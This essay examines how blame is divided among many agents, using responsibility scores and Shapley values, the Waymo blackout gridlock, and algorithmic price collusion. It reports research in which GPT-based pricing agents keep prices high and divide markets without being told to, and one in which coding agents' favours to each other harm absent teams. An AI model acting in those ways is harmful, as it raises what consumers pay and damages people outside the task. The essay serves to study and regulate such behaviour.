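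*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018; first published in 2004) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a degree of responsibility. An agent's score is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that agent. An agent that is not a cause scores 0. In the paper's main example, a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0. Five voters would have to switch before any remaining supporter's vote became decisive, so each supporter scores 1/6. In a 6 to 5 vote, each of the six supporters scores 1. With three equally loud robots, one other robot has to stop first, so each scores ½.

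The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the harm by averaging over every order in which the robots could start pushing, one after another. In each order, the robot whose start brings the noise to 4 units counts as causing the whole disturbance. Each robot's share is the fraction of orders in which it is that robot, so three equally loud robots each get ⅓.

The tests differ more when the robots are unequal. Suppose one robot makes 3 units of noise and two others make 1 each, for a total of 5. Removing the loud robot would reduce the noise to 2, but removing one quiet robot would leave it at 4. Of the six orders in which the robots could start, the loud robot raises the noise from below 4 to at least 4 in the four where it starts second or third, and each quiet robot does so in one.

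| Case | Harm avoided if this agent alone had acted differently? | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots push, 2 units each | Yes, for both | 1 each | ½ each |
| Three robots push, 2 units each | No, for all | ½ each | ⅓ each |
| Loud robot, 3 units | Yes | 1 | ⅔ |
| Two quiet robots with it, 1 unit each | No, for both | ½ each | ⅙ each |
| Vote of 11 to 0 | No, for all | ⅙ each | 1/11 each |
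| Vote of 6 to 5, majority voters | Yes, for all six | 1 each | ⅙ each |

Shapley values add up to the whole harm, so they suit dividing a bill, but degrees of responsibility have no fixed total. The eleven voters' scores add up to almost 2 and the six voters' scores to 6, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the score doesn't behave like a probability. Degree of responsibility is more useful than a Shapley value for planning, because it reflects how many others would have to change before one agent's restraint made a difference. At the doorway, if all ten robots go, each scores 1/9, because eight others would have to wait first.

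Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what an agent knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The man with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. By this measure, a robot that doesn't know pushing could cause noise has no blame for the noise, though it may still be the right robot to retrain. Chockler and Halpern add that in legal arguments, what an agent should have known may matter more than what it did know.

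### Choosing which robots to retrain

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, use a test of this kind to decide which robots should change. They argue that the message-passing search used by Choudhury and colleagues becomes impractical for large teams. In Rustagi and Saisubramanian's method, RECON, a central monitor calculates the joint penalty and divides it among the robots, and each then plans alone.

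To find a robot's share, the program asks how low the penalty could have been if only that robot's contribution had been different. It changes only features that bear on the harm. If robots with large shelves block a corridor, for example, it imagines a robot with a smaller shelf, because moving the robot to another place would reveal little about the effect of the shelf. Apart from a tiny constant, robot *i*'s score is

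bᵢ = ½ (Nₘₐₓ + N − Nᵢ),

where N is the current penalty, Nₘₐₓ is the worst possible one and Nᵢ is the lowest that robot *i* could have achieved. The program divides N in proportion to the scores.

Suppose the penalty is 8 out of a possible 10. Robot 1 could have reduced it to 2, and robot 2 could not have reduced it at all. Their scores are 8 and 5, so robot 1 gets about 4.9 of the penalty and robot 2 about 3.1. The formula therefore gives a substantial share of the penalty even to a robot that could not have reduced it, so the method always identifies at least one robot to retrain. When no robot could have reduced the penalty alone, all the scores are equal and the robots share it equally.

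Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON on underwater robots that can damage coral, kitchen robots that must keep food away from garbage, and warehouse robots that can block corridors. They retrained between 10 and 100 per cent of a group of 25 robots, starting with the most blamed. Retraining a minority often reduced the penalty considerably. In some cases harm remained even after all the robots had been retrained, because their tasks took priority. When half the robots were retrained, RECON beat the other methods in all three domains. With 100 robots, it took 4 minutes for the coral task and about three and a half hours for the kitchen task.

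Rustagi and Saisubramanian also ran the coral task with two real robots, on a map where some side effects were unavoidable. The rate of side-effect encounters was 40.3 per cent when the robots ignored the problem and 10.3 per cent with a version of RECON that extends the penalties to situations not seen before. A method that rewarded each robot for considering others did worse than ignoring the problem, at 46.8 per cent. They suggest that this method's smaller penalties made the robots less cautious.

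RECON gains speed by using a cruder rule, in which each robot's penalty depends only on its own state. A robot that learns to keep a large shelf out of a corridor will therefore do so even when the corridor is empty, whereas neighbours that coordinate can take turns.

Identifying the harmful action precisely can also help agents that write software. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) examines language-model agents whose favours to one another can harm absent teams. Penalizing harmful favours made the agents safer, but partly because they cooperated less. One automatic check listed all recently edited files whenever errors appeared, and it lowered the rate of harmful favours from 43.9 to 25.5 per cent. Another traced the errors to the exact code responsible. It lowered the rate to 20.7 per cent, and the agents granted more favours overall than they did without any check.

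### Responsibility for simulated crashes

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, apply the Shapley value to crashes. For each moment before a crash, they imagine some of the vehicles taking the safest action while the others repeat what they actually did. After that moment, all the vehicles behave as safely as possible. Their program calculates the probability of a crash for every possible group of vehicles taking the safest action, adds up the results over time, and divides responsibility so that the shares total 1.

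They tested this on three simulated crashes based on scenarios from the US road safety agency:

- A car hits a pedestrian who is standing still, while another car drives beside it. The first car gets 1 and the second 0.
- A car making a U-turn collides with a motorcycle. Each gets 0.5, and a third vehicle nearby gets 0.
- A car leaving a petrol station merges into the path of a truck. The car gets 1 and the truck 0.

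The scores depend heavily on which actions the model includes for each vehicle. The motorcycle gets half the responsibility because it could have stopped, while the truck gets none because its only option in the model is to keep driving in its lane. If the truck had been able to brake in time, it would have shared the responsibility. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that the score leaves out law and convention, which blame rules such as RSS start from.

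Responsibility also depends on timing. Every manoeuvre in these tests is certain to succeed, and everyone behaves perfectly after the moment in question. An earlier mistake therefore adds nothing to a driver's score if the vehicles could still have avoided the crash afterwards, so all the responsibility falls on the last moment when someone could have prevented it.

The calculation also slows as vehicles are added, taking at most 3 seconds for two vehicles but 88 seconds for three. Niu and colleagues propose a shortcut that first selects the vehicles that could have lowered the risk by acting differently on their own. But it has the same weakness as the simplest test. If any two of three vehicles are enough to cause a crash and all three contribute at once, the shortcut selects none of them.

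### Can an act be wrong if it makes no difference?

Philosophers disagree about cases like the three equally loud robots. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a third at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed the victim, so neither shooter's act makes the victim worse off, given what the other does. Parfit argued that an act can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

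The opposing view is that an act can't be wrong because of a harm that would have happened anyway. The shooters may be wrong to intend or risk a killing, but the death gives neither a reason to hold back if the other is certain to fire. On this view, the group did something wrong that neither shooter did.

Parfit defined the group as the smallest set of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This definition works for the two shooters, but with three equally loud robots, any two could have prevented the disturbance, so three pairs fit the definition and there is no reason to choose among them.

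The two views disagree less when a robot is uncertain what the others will do. Suppose each of the other two robots pushes half the time, independently. A third robot's push changes the outcome when exactly one of them is pushing, which also happens half the time. Even someone who cares only about whether a push changes the outcome then has a reason to object to it beforehand. The views still disagree when the robot can be sure that enough others will push to cause the outcome without it.

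Duijf, Tamminga and Van De Putte (2021), in *An impossibility result on methodological individualism*, prove that, in one established logic, statements about what a group may do cannot always be reduced to statements about its members. The logic can describe every combination of individual actions, omissions, abilities and obligations, but no statement in it is equivalent to "this group performs a permissible group action" when the group has at least two members. A group action is permissible if no alternative is at least as good whatever outsiders do and better in some case.

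At a doorway, exactly one of two robots should go through. At a heavy crate, both should lift or neither should. In each situation, whether a robot should act or hold back depends on what the other robot does. Neither option is always at least as good as the other, so both are permissible for each robot. If both robots act and the situations are otherwise alike, every statement about the individuals in this logic has the same truth value at the doorway as at the crate. Yet the pair has acted permissibly only at the crate.

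The theorem doesn't rule out a richer language for individuals that could express the difference. It also doesn't rule out giving each robot a rule that keeps the pair safe, such as "the left robot goes and the right one waits". But to choose such rules, the designer has to know whether the robots are facing a doorway or a crate.

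## Robotaxis that stalled together in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco produced a side effect much like the noise from the box-pushing robots, negligible from one machine but serious from many at once. Waymo is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. That day a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city, and many traffic signals went dark. *Waymo vows to improve emergency response protocols after San Francisco power outage* (Reuters, 2025) reports that the outage affected about 130,000 residents.

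Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for it before going. Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion.

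Waymo (2026) later gave more detail to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service. The city's emergency services responded through SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The two filings together give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first signals fail, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
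| 14:18 | Dispatchers send firefighters to the substation, where they have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a stopped Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 17:32 | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
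| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives the most reports of trouble with driverless cars |

A stopped car satisfies almost any rule that prevents collisions, so such rules offer no protection against this kind of harm.

### Why a cautious request can block a street

This simple queue, with illustrative numbers rather than Waymo's, shows how the backlog could arise. Suppose ten remote workers serve 800 cars and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the workers can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day each car sends one request every two hours. The workers then receive about seven requests a minute, and hardly any car waits for a free worker.

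Suppose that in a blackout each car meets a dark signal every five minutes and asks for help at one in five of them. Each car then asks once per 25 minutes of driving, so 800 cars send 32 requests a minute. The workers can answer 20 a minute, so the queue grows by 12 cars a minute at first. It grows more slowly as more cars stop, because a waiting car sends no new requests. It levels off when 300 cars are stopped and the 500 still driving send 20 requests a minute, which the workers can keep up with.

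| Cars in the blackout | Requests per minute at first | Cars stopped at any time, once the queue settles | Time each stop lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | At most 1 | 30 seconds |
| 400 | 16 | Fewer than 10 | About half a minute |
| 600 | 24 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 800 | 32 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 1,600 | 64 | 1,100 | 55 minutes |

Above 500 cars, every extra car adds one stopped car and no moving ones, even though each car behaves the same way in the last row as in the first. The problem is that the requests have a common cause. On a normal day, cars run into difficulty at different times, so a few workers can serve a large fleet, but a blackout makes all the cars send requests at once.

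The limit here applies to the fleet's total requests, which must not exceed what the workers can answer. If each car had an equal share of one request every 40 minutes, some shares would go unused, like those of the two robots in the aisle. It seems better to tell every car about the blackout, so that it has less reason to ask. If the cars asked at one dark signal in ten instead of one in five, 800 cars would send 16 requests a minute and the queue would almost disappear.

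Waymo has taken a similar approach. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so its cars have more context and send fewer requests. It has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks early on as a precaution, and that they worked in smaller outages.

The actual number of workers on duty that evening is not public. Waymo (2026) says it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. At a city hearing in March, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered questions from US Senator Ed Markey, but none disclosed how often remote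 staff intervene.

The overload also slowed the telephone line that emergency services use to get a car moved. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 15:00 and 20:00 and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At the March hearing, Waymo attributed the slow answers to the same surge in requests. If a car blocks an ambulance, how long it stays there may therefore depend on hundreds of cars elsewhere.

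There had been a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the line. According to SFMTA, Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

### Two accounts of the gridlock

Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark traffic signals, and says its own delays contributed in some cases. Residents saw the cars as the obstacle. One told Fortune (2025) that five Waymo cars were crowding the intersection outside his home and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them.

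The city's figures support parts of both accounts. SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 14:00 and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter involved several cars. In seven, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. But 911 calls were about 40 per cent above average, and the large majority were unrelated to driverless cars. SFMTA concedes that it is hard to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the outage.

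Waymo at first refused to disclose how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. Three weeks later it told the commission that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 23:00, and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. (SFCTA's summary of the March hearing turns this into more than 1,500 stalled cars, which is more than Waymo had there.)

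Neither count measures the harm well. Waymo points out that its 1,593 stops include cars held up by ordinary traffic and by other drivers. SFMTA believes its count of 42 is too low because staff were busy with the emergency and didn't report everything. The number of times a Waymo car obstructed a street probably lies somewhere in the wide range between the two.

Waymo adds that in over 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself, but a car that blocked a bus for 40 minutes before driving off would count among them. Data on how long and where each car stopped would settle much of the disagreement, but Waymo treats its regular reports of this data as confidential, and the city cannot see them.

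### The Fourth of July

The next large failure, on 4 July 2026, had a different trigger. More than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the holiday, which included fireworks launched from the Golden Gate Bridge. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, a park beside the bridge, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 of them blocked the only parking area for the show for hours. Waymo blamed severe congestion, crowds and unplanned road closures. Some cars ran out of charge while they idled, and crews had to tow them, The Next Web (2026) reports.

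Many people in the area also lost mobile phone service, a problem that marking the blackout on the cars' maps would not have solved. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless cars, told ABC7 San Francisco that a car without communications can't get help, and that even with communications, a few dozen remote assistants can't free 100 cars at once. In the queue above, if the connection were lost, no car would get an answer, and every car that needed one would stay where it was.

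Cars can also stop one another directly. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED that when Waymo cars travel in a line and the first can't handle a situation, the others stop behind it and block the road.

The city's transport agency also apologized for its own failures that night, which included half-mile queues for buses. The city has little authority over driverless cars, so in mid-July Mayor Daniel Lurie asked California's transportation secretary for statewide standards. He wants companies to prove before deployment that their cars can handle large crowds and changing traffic patterns. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), he also wants more openness about major events and an override that works, after reports that the manual overrides had failed on 4 July.

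### What California's rules specify

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, had already adopted new rules in April 2026. The rules for cars in regular service are in its *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1 Article 3.8*. The emergency requirements apply from 1 July 2026, three days before the fireworks.

| Rule | Applies to | Limitation |
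|---|---|---|
| Staff must answer the emergency telephone line within 30 seconds | The company's support service | Covers calls from officials, not requests from cars |
| An official using a car's voice link must reach staff within 30 seconds | A single car | The official must be near the car |
| Staff must be able to immobilize a car, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it | A single car | Clears a street one car at a time |
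| The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid a marked area within two minutes | The fleet | An official has to mark the area first |
| The DMV may reduce the number of cars, their area or their hours | The fleet | The DMV has to identify a problem first |
| The company must report immobilized cars every quarter | Single cars, reported together | Comes after the event |

None of these rules explicitly prohibits gridlock or congestion. To get a permit, a company has to satisfy the DMV that its system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury, or of making an injury worse. Delaying an ambulance might count as making an injury worse, but trapping a bus would not.

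The two-minute rule comes closest to prohibiting a joint state, and an earlier draft did prohibit one. That draft defined an avoidance area as a place where operating driverless cars "is prohibited". Commenters objected that this went beyond the state law behind it. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department then changed the definition so that a company only has to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. The department's press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), still describes the stricter version, in which cars inside must leave and no others may enter.

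The difference matters when a car is stuck. During the blackout, the city sent messages at 17:32 and 17:37 telling companies to avoid the area around the second fire, and at 17:43 dispatchers were asking Waymo to remove a car that fully blocked Grant Avenue. Under the adopted wording, a company could meet the rule by issuing its direction in time, even if the car stayed there.

A limit on fleet size would address the queue more directly, since 400 cars in the example cause almost no delay and 800 cause a long one. But the rules don't set a limit in advance. The DMV can impose one immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". California DMV's *Express Terms Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1 Article 3.7*, a January 2026 draft, defines this as a substantial likelihood of severe injury or of making one worse, so blocked streets alone may not qualify. The department can also impose milder restrictions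 without finding an imminent hazard.

In November 2026 the DMV found an imminent hazard and banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then paused freeway driving nationwide (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The ban followed incidents in which cars drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). It covers the whole fleet, but the danger did not come from many cars acting together.

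### Writing a rule against gridlock

A regulator could prohibit the outcome itself, for example by allowing no more than five of a company's cars within any 500 metres to stand in traffic lanes for over two minutes. But on 4 July, crowds and closed roads would have stopped some cars whatever their software did. The company could break such a rule because of other people's driving, and the regulator would face the same attribution problem that SFMTA describes.

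It may be easier to regulate what the company controls. SFMTA proposes that companies have emergency plans, test them in exercises with the city, and update them as their fleets grow. The requirements would increase with fleet size. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman similarly says that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should require proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's current rulemaking needed to address.

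National standards are still a proposal. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Kevin Mullin that would require response plans, a hotline staffed around the clock and a way for officials to mark areas to avoid. It would also direct NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, to develop emergency standards for driverless cars. Waymo supports a federal framework. Federal authority could limit what California can require, since the legal blog Inside Global Tech notes that some of the state's design requirements, such as the voice link, may intrude on matters NHTSA regulates.

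For the queue in the example, a workable rule would require enough remote staff to keep up if every car in the fleet meets dark signals at once. That would take more than 16 workers for 800 cars and more than 32 for 1,600, and a regulator could check the staffing before the company added cars. The rule would not be enough when the phone network fails, because the cars would then need a way to clear the road without help.

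## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high without an agreement

US competition law doesn't prohibit high prices as such, just as California's rules for driverless cars don't explicitly prohibit gridlock, but the omission in competition law is deliberate. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, such as a pact between rivals to fix a price. Suppose two petrol stations watch each other's signs, and each keeps its price high because it expects the other to match any cut. Drivers may pay as much as they would under a pact, but neither station has broken the law. Lawyers call this tacit collusion. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) quotes a 1993 Supreme Court decision that calls it "not in itself unlawful".

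Courts insist on an agreement for practical reasons. They can't easily tell tacit collusion from a firm's independent decision to take its rivals into account, and they have no good remedy for tacit collusion. In a 1988 case, Judge Stephen Breyer asked how anyone could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors".

The ban on agreements prevents high prices only when sellers need an agreement to keep prices high. Sellers often need one when there are many of them and human managers set the prices. Pricing software may change this, because two programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating.

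### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had two programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program sold a product that cost 1 per unit to make, and customers could buy either product or neither. If each seller picks its most profitable price given the other's, both charge about 1.47. This is the Nash equilibrium of a single period, and economists call it the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about 1.92.

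The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period. That makes 225 possible situations and 3,375 combinations of situation and price. The program keeps a score Q for each combination and updates it after every period:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation).

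The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ, here 0.95, is the weight on future profit. The programs choose prices at random at first, then increasingly choose the price with the highest score.

To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues used the profit gain

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ),

where π is the average profit per seller, πᴺ the profit at competitive prices and πᴹ the profit at monopoly prices. Depending on the settings for learning and experimentation, Δ was between 70 and 90 per cent.

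The programs might have charged high prices because they had learned badly rather than because they had learned to collude. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period and watched how the other responded. Suppose both had settled at a price of 1.78 and there are 100 potential customers per period, so that each seller earns about 32.3. A seller that cuts its price to 1.58 earns about 35.5 in that period. Its rival then lowers its own price to about 1.54, the price-cutter charges about the same, and both earn roughly 25. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the punishment made the price cut unprofitable.

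Two further tests support this explanation. Programs without memory, which can't punish anyone, priced almost competitively. When the programs put a weight of only 0.35 on future profit, so that punishment mattered less, the profit gain fell from 85 to 16 per cent. The limited choice of prices could by itself produce a gain of about 12 per cent, which is most of what remained.

More sellers made collusion harder but did not end it. The profit gain was 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four. In early laboratory experiments, by contrast, groups of four or more people almost never managed to collude tacitly.

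### Objections to the early experiments

With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle. A shop that changed its prices every hour would need 97 years, and one that changed them every minute would need more than a year and a half. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that prices begin to rise much earlier. A firm would also have to tolerate a long period of random prices, during which a competitor could exploit it.

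Other researchers doubt that the programs learn to collude. Hartline and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, which concluded that there was not enough evidence from the simulations that such programs systematically learn collusive strategies. They also cite Abada and Lambin, who traced some high prices to programs that had not experimented enough to discover that a lower price would be more profitable.

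Whether prices stay high also depends on how the market is modeled. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lets the sellers change prices at different times, as real shops do. High prices then become unlikely in many environments if the programs have no memory. For programs that react to a rival's price, collusion largely survives the change in timing if they see the rival's current price, but becomes fragile if they see only its average price since their own last update. In a different model, where firms choose quantities instead of prices, some learning methods reach the competitive result, according to the review of earlier work in *Institutional AI* (2026). *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that, with few exceptions, the research covers markets with only two sellers.

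Some evidence comes from real markets. Hartline and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that prices rose substantially after both stations in a local duopoly switched to pricing software. One would expect this pattern from tacit collusion, but price data alone don't show what the software had learned.

### Language models need no training period

The objection about slow learning does not apply to language models, because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, ran two agents based on GPT-4 in the same simulated market for 300 periods at a time. Every period, each agent received the last 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written to itself. It then wrote new notes and chose a price. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and they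 were not told that the competitor was a program. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. The first repeated the instruction not to "take actions which undermine profitability", and the second included a reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Both led to prices above the competitive level. The average price was about 1.69 with the second version and clearly higher with the first, where prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price and total profits came close to a monopolist's.

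When agents with the two wordings competed, the one with the second wording charged less and earned more. The first wording is most profitable when the rival uses it too, which may happen without any agreement if many sellers copy the same popular instructions.

The agents' notes suggest why they kept prices high. Agents given the first wording wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether such thoughts affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. Over 3,024 trials, this raised the price by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time, but that alone would not easily explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

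In practice, the agents retaliated only mildly. With the first wording, when a rival's price fell by 0.20, the agent's price was on average only about 0.02 lower in the next period, and the effect then faded. At near-monopoly prices, a rival facing only this response would still gain by cutting its price for one period. The expectation of a price war therefore seems to matter more than any punishment the agents carry out, unlike in the Q-learning experiments.

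In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test of the first wording with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2 per seller, compared with 22.3 at competitive prices and 33.8 at monopoly prices. That is a profit gain of about 43 per cent, roughly half that of the Q-learning programs. Greater ability did not make GPT-5.2 price competitively, though newer models may well behave differently.

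Pricing agents can also collude by dividing a market, not only by keeping the price of one product high. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents that sold several products divided the market, so they competed less on each product.

A regulator who tried to control the instructions would find their effects hard to predict. Fish and colleagues changed the second wording to tell agents that early profits are better than later ones, which should have made the agents give less weight to future price wars. The average price hardly moved, and the agents wrote about price wars more often than before. Asking the model doesn't help either, since ChatGPT told the researchers that it would not lead them to collude with other sellers.

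### Testing each seller for regret

Hartline and colleagues propose judging a seller by its record of prices, without looking for an agreement or inspecting its software. The test uses regret, the extra profit the seller could have made by charging different prices, given what its rivals and customers did.

For example, a seller pays 2 per unit and can charge 4, 9 or 10 on each of three days. On day 1, customers will pay no more than 4, and the seller sells 10 units at that price. On days 2 and 3, demand is higher and the seller's rival charges 10. The seller also charges 10 and sells 5 units a day. It could have sold 7 a day at 9, or 11 a day at 4.

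| Day | Price charged | Profit made | Profit at 4 | Profit at 9 | Profit at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | 22 | 49 | 40 |
| 3 | 10 | 40 | 22 | 49 | 40 |
| Total | | 100 | 64 | 98 | 80 |

The simplest measure, external regret, compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. That price is 9, which would have earned 98. The seller earned 100, so it has no external regret, even though it matched its rival's high price on both busy days.

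Calibrated regret, also called swap regret, is stricter. It asks whether the seller would have gained by replacing one of its prices with another wherever that price occurred. Replacing 10 with 9 and keeping 4 gives 20 + 49 + 49 = 118, so the total regret is 18, or 6 per day. In general,

regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)],

where pₜ is the price in period t, uₜ(p) is the profit that a price p would have earned in that period, T is the number of periods, and σ is a rule that replaces each price with another or leaves it alone.

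Hartline and colleagues count a seller as plausibly non-collusive if its calibrated regret shrinks towards zero over time. They use this stricter measure because a seller can use what it knows about demand to hide its collusion on busy days, as in this case. If all sellers pass, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the one-period market, the kind of equilibrium the traffic light at the doorway produced. In standard models of price competition, this means competitive prices. The audit therefore replaces a joint prohibition with a rule for each seller that it can obey whatever the others do.

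The audit treats the rival's past prices as fixed. In Calvano and colleagues' market, a seller charging 1.78 would have earned about 3 more in each period by charging 1.58, so it has regret. This holds even if the seller is right to expect that its rival would punish a price cut. Breyer thought a court could not order firms to set prices as if their competitors would not react. The audit in effect requires this, and it can do so because it tests the seller's record instead of its reasons.

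### What the auditor has to know

A regulator can see what a seller sold at a price of 10 but not what it would have sold at 9. The original audit therefore requires the software to give every price some chance of being chosen in every period. If the chance of charging 9 is 5 per cent, for example, the auditor can give each sale at 9 a weight of 20 to estimate what the seller would have sold if it had always charged 9. Hartline and colleagues show how to add this experimentation to any good pricing algorithm at a small cost in profit.

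*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement because a seller may have innocent reasons to avoid certain prices. Where data are missing, the paper's audit assumes the highest regret consistent with what the seller did record. The seller must show that its regret is low.

Costs are a bigger problem, because the auditor knows only a range of possible costs and the seller passes if its regret is low for any cost within that range. Suppose the seller in the example had traded only on the busy days. With a cost of 6.5 instead of 2, prices of 9 and 10 would have been equally profitable, so it would have had no regret. Its price on day 1 rules out that cost, because a seller with a cost of 6.5 would not charge 4. In simulations with Q-learning, the 2025 audit detected high prices when the range of costs was narrow and missed them when the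 range extended far above the true cost. Hartline and colleagues conclude that regulators may have to investigate which costs are reasonable in a given market.

The audit also fails sellers that price badly without keeping prices high, including some that charge too little. Hartline and colleagues don't consider this a serious drawback, because good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain and a firm has no business reason to use a bad one. That may be too strict for a small shop. The audit also needs a great deal of data, so it suits online markets with frequent sales better than a local rental market with six landlords.

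### High prices without threats

Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can stay high even if neither seller's software contains a threat, so banning software that threatens rivals may not be enough.

In their simplest model, two sellers with no costs compete for a buyer who will pay up to 1 and always takes the lower price. Competition in a single period drives the price almost to zero. The first seller uses a learning algorithm that is guaranteed to have little regret in the long run. The second draws its price at random from a fixed distribution, so it can't punish or reward the first.

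Suppose the second seller's price is above any level p between 0.37 and 1 with probability 0.37/p. If the first seller charges 0.37, it always makes the sale and earns 0.37. If it charges 0.74, it makes the sale half the time and again earns 0.37 on average. Every price in this range earns it the same on average, so a tiny change to the distribution makes a price just below 1 its best choice. The second seller then undercuts it about 63 per cent of the time and also earns about 0.37 per period. The buyer pays 0.74 on average, which matches the figure Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated numerically.

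Even a crude strategy can keep prices high. If the second seller picks a price uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the first seller earns the most by charging ½. The first then earns 0.25 per period and the second earns 0.125. The general proof guarantees the second seller only about 1 per cent of the monopoly revenue, so the phrase "near-monopoly prices" fits the calculated examples better than the theorem.

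Both sellers look reasonable, since the first uses a method that researchers had proposed as a model of competitive behaviour and the second ignores its rival. If the first seller's algorithm has no calibrated regret and the second chooses its distribution well, neither can gain more than a negligible amount by switching algorithms.

The audit still catches the second seller. The first seller's price stays just below 1, so the second could have earned almost 1 per period by always charging slightly less, but it earned only 0.37. Constant undercutting would soon have led the first seller to lower its price, but the audit ignores such reactions. Hartline and colleagues gave this reply in 2025 and added that two sellers can't both have vanishing calibrated regret while their prices stay above the competitive level.

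| Sellers | Prices | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Both have no calibrated regret | Competitive | Both pass |
| One has no calibrated regret, the other sets prices at random from a well-chosen fixed distribution | High | The second fails |
| Both have no external regret | Sometimes high | At least one fails if prices stay high |
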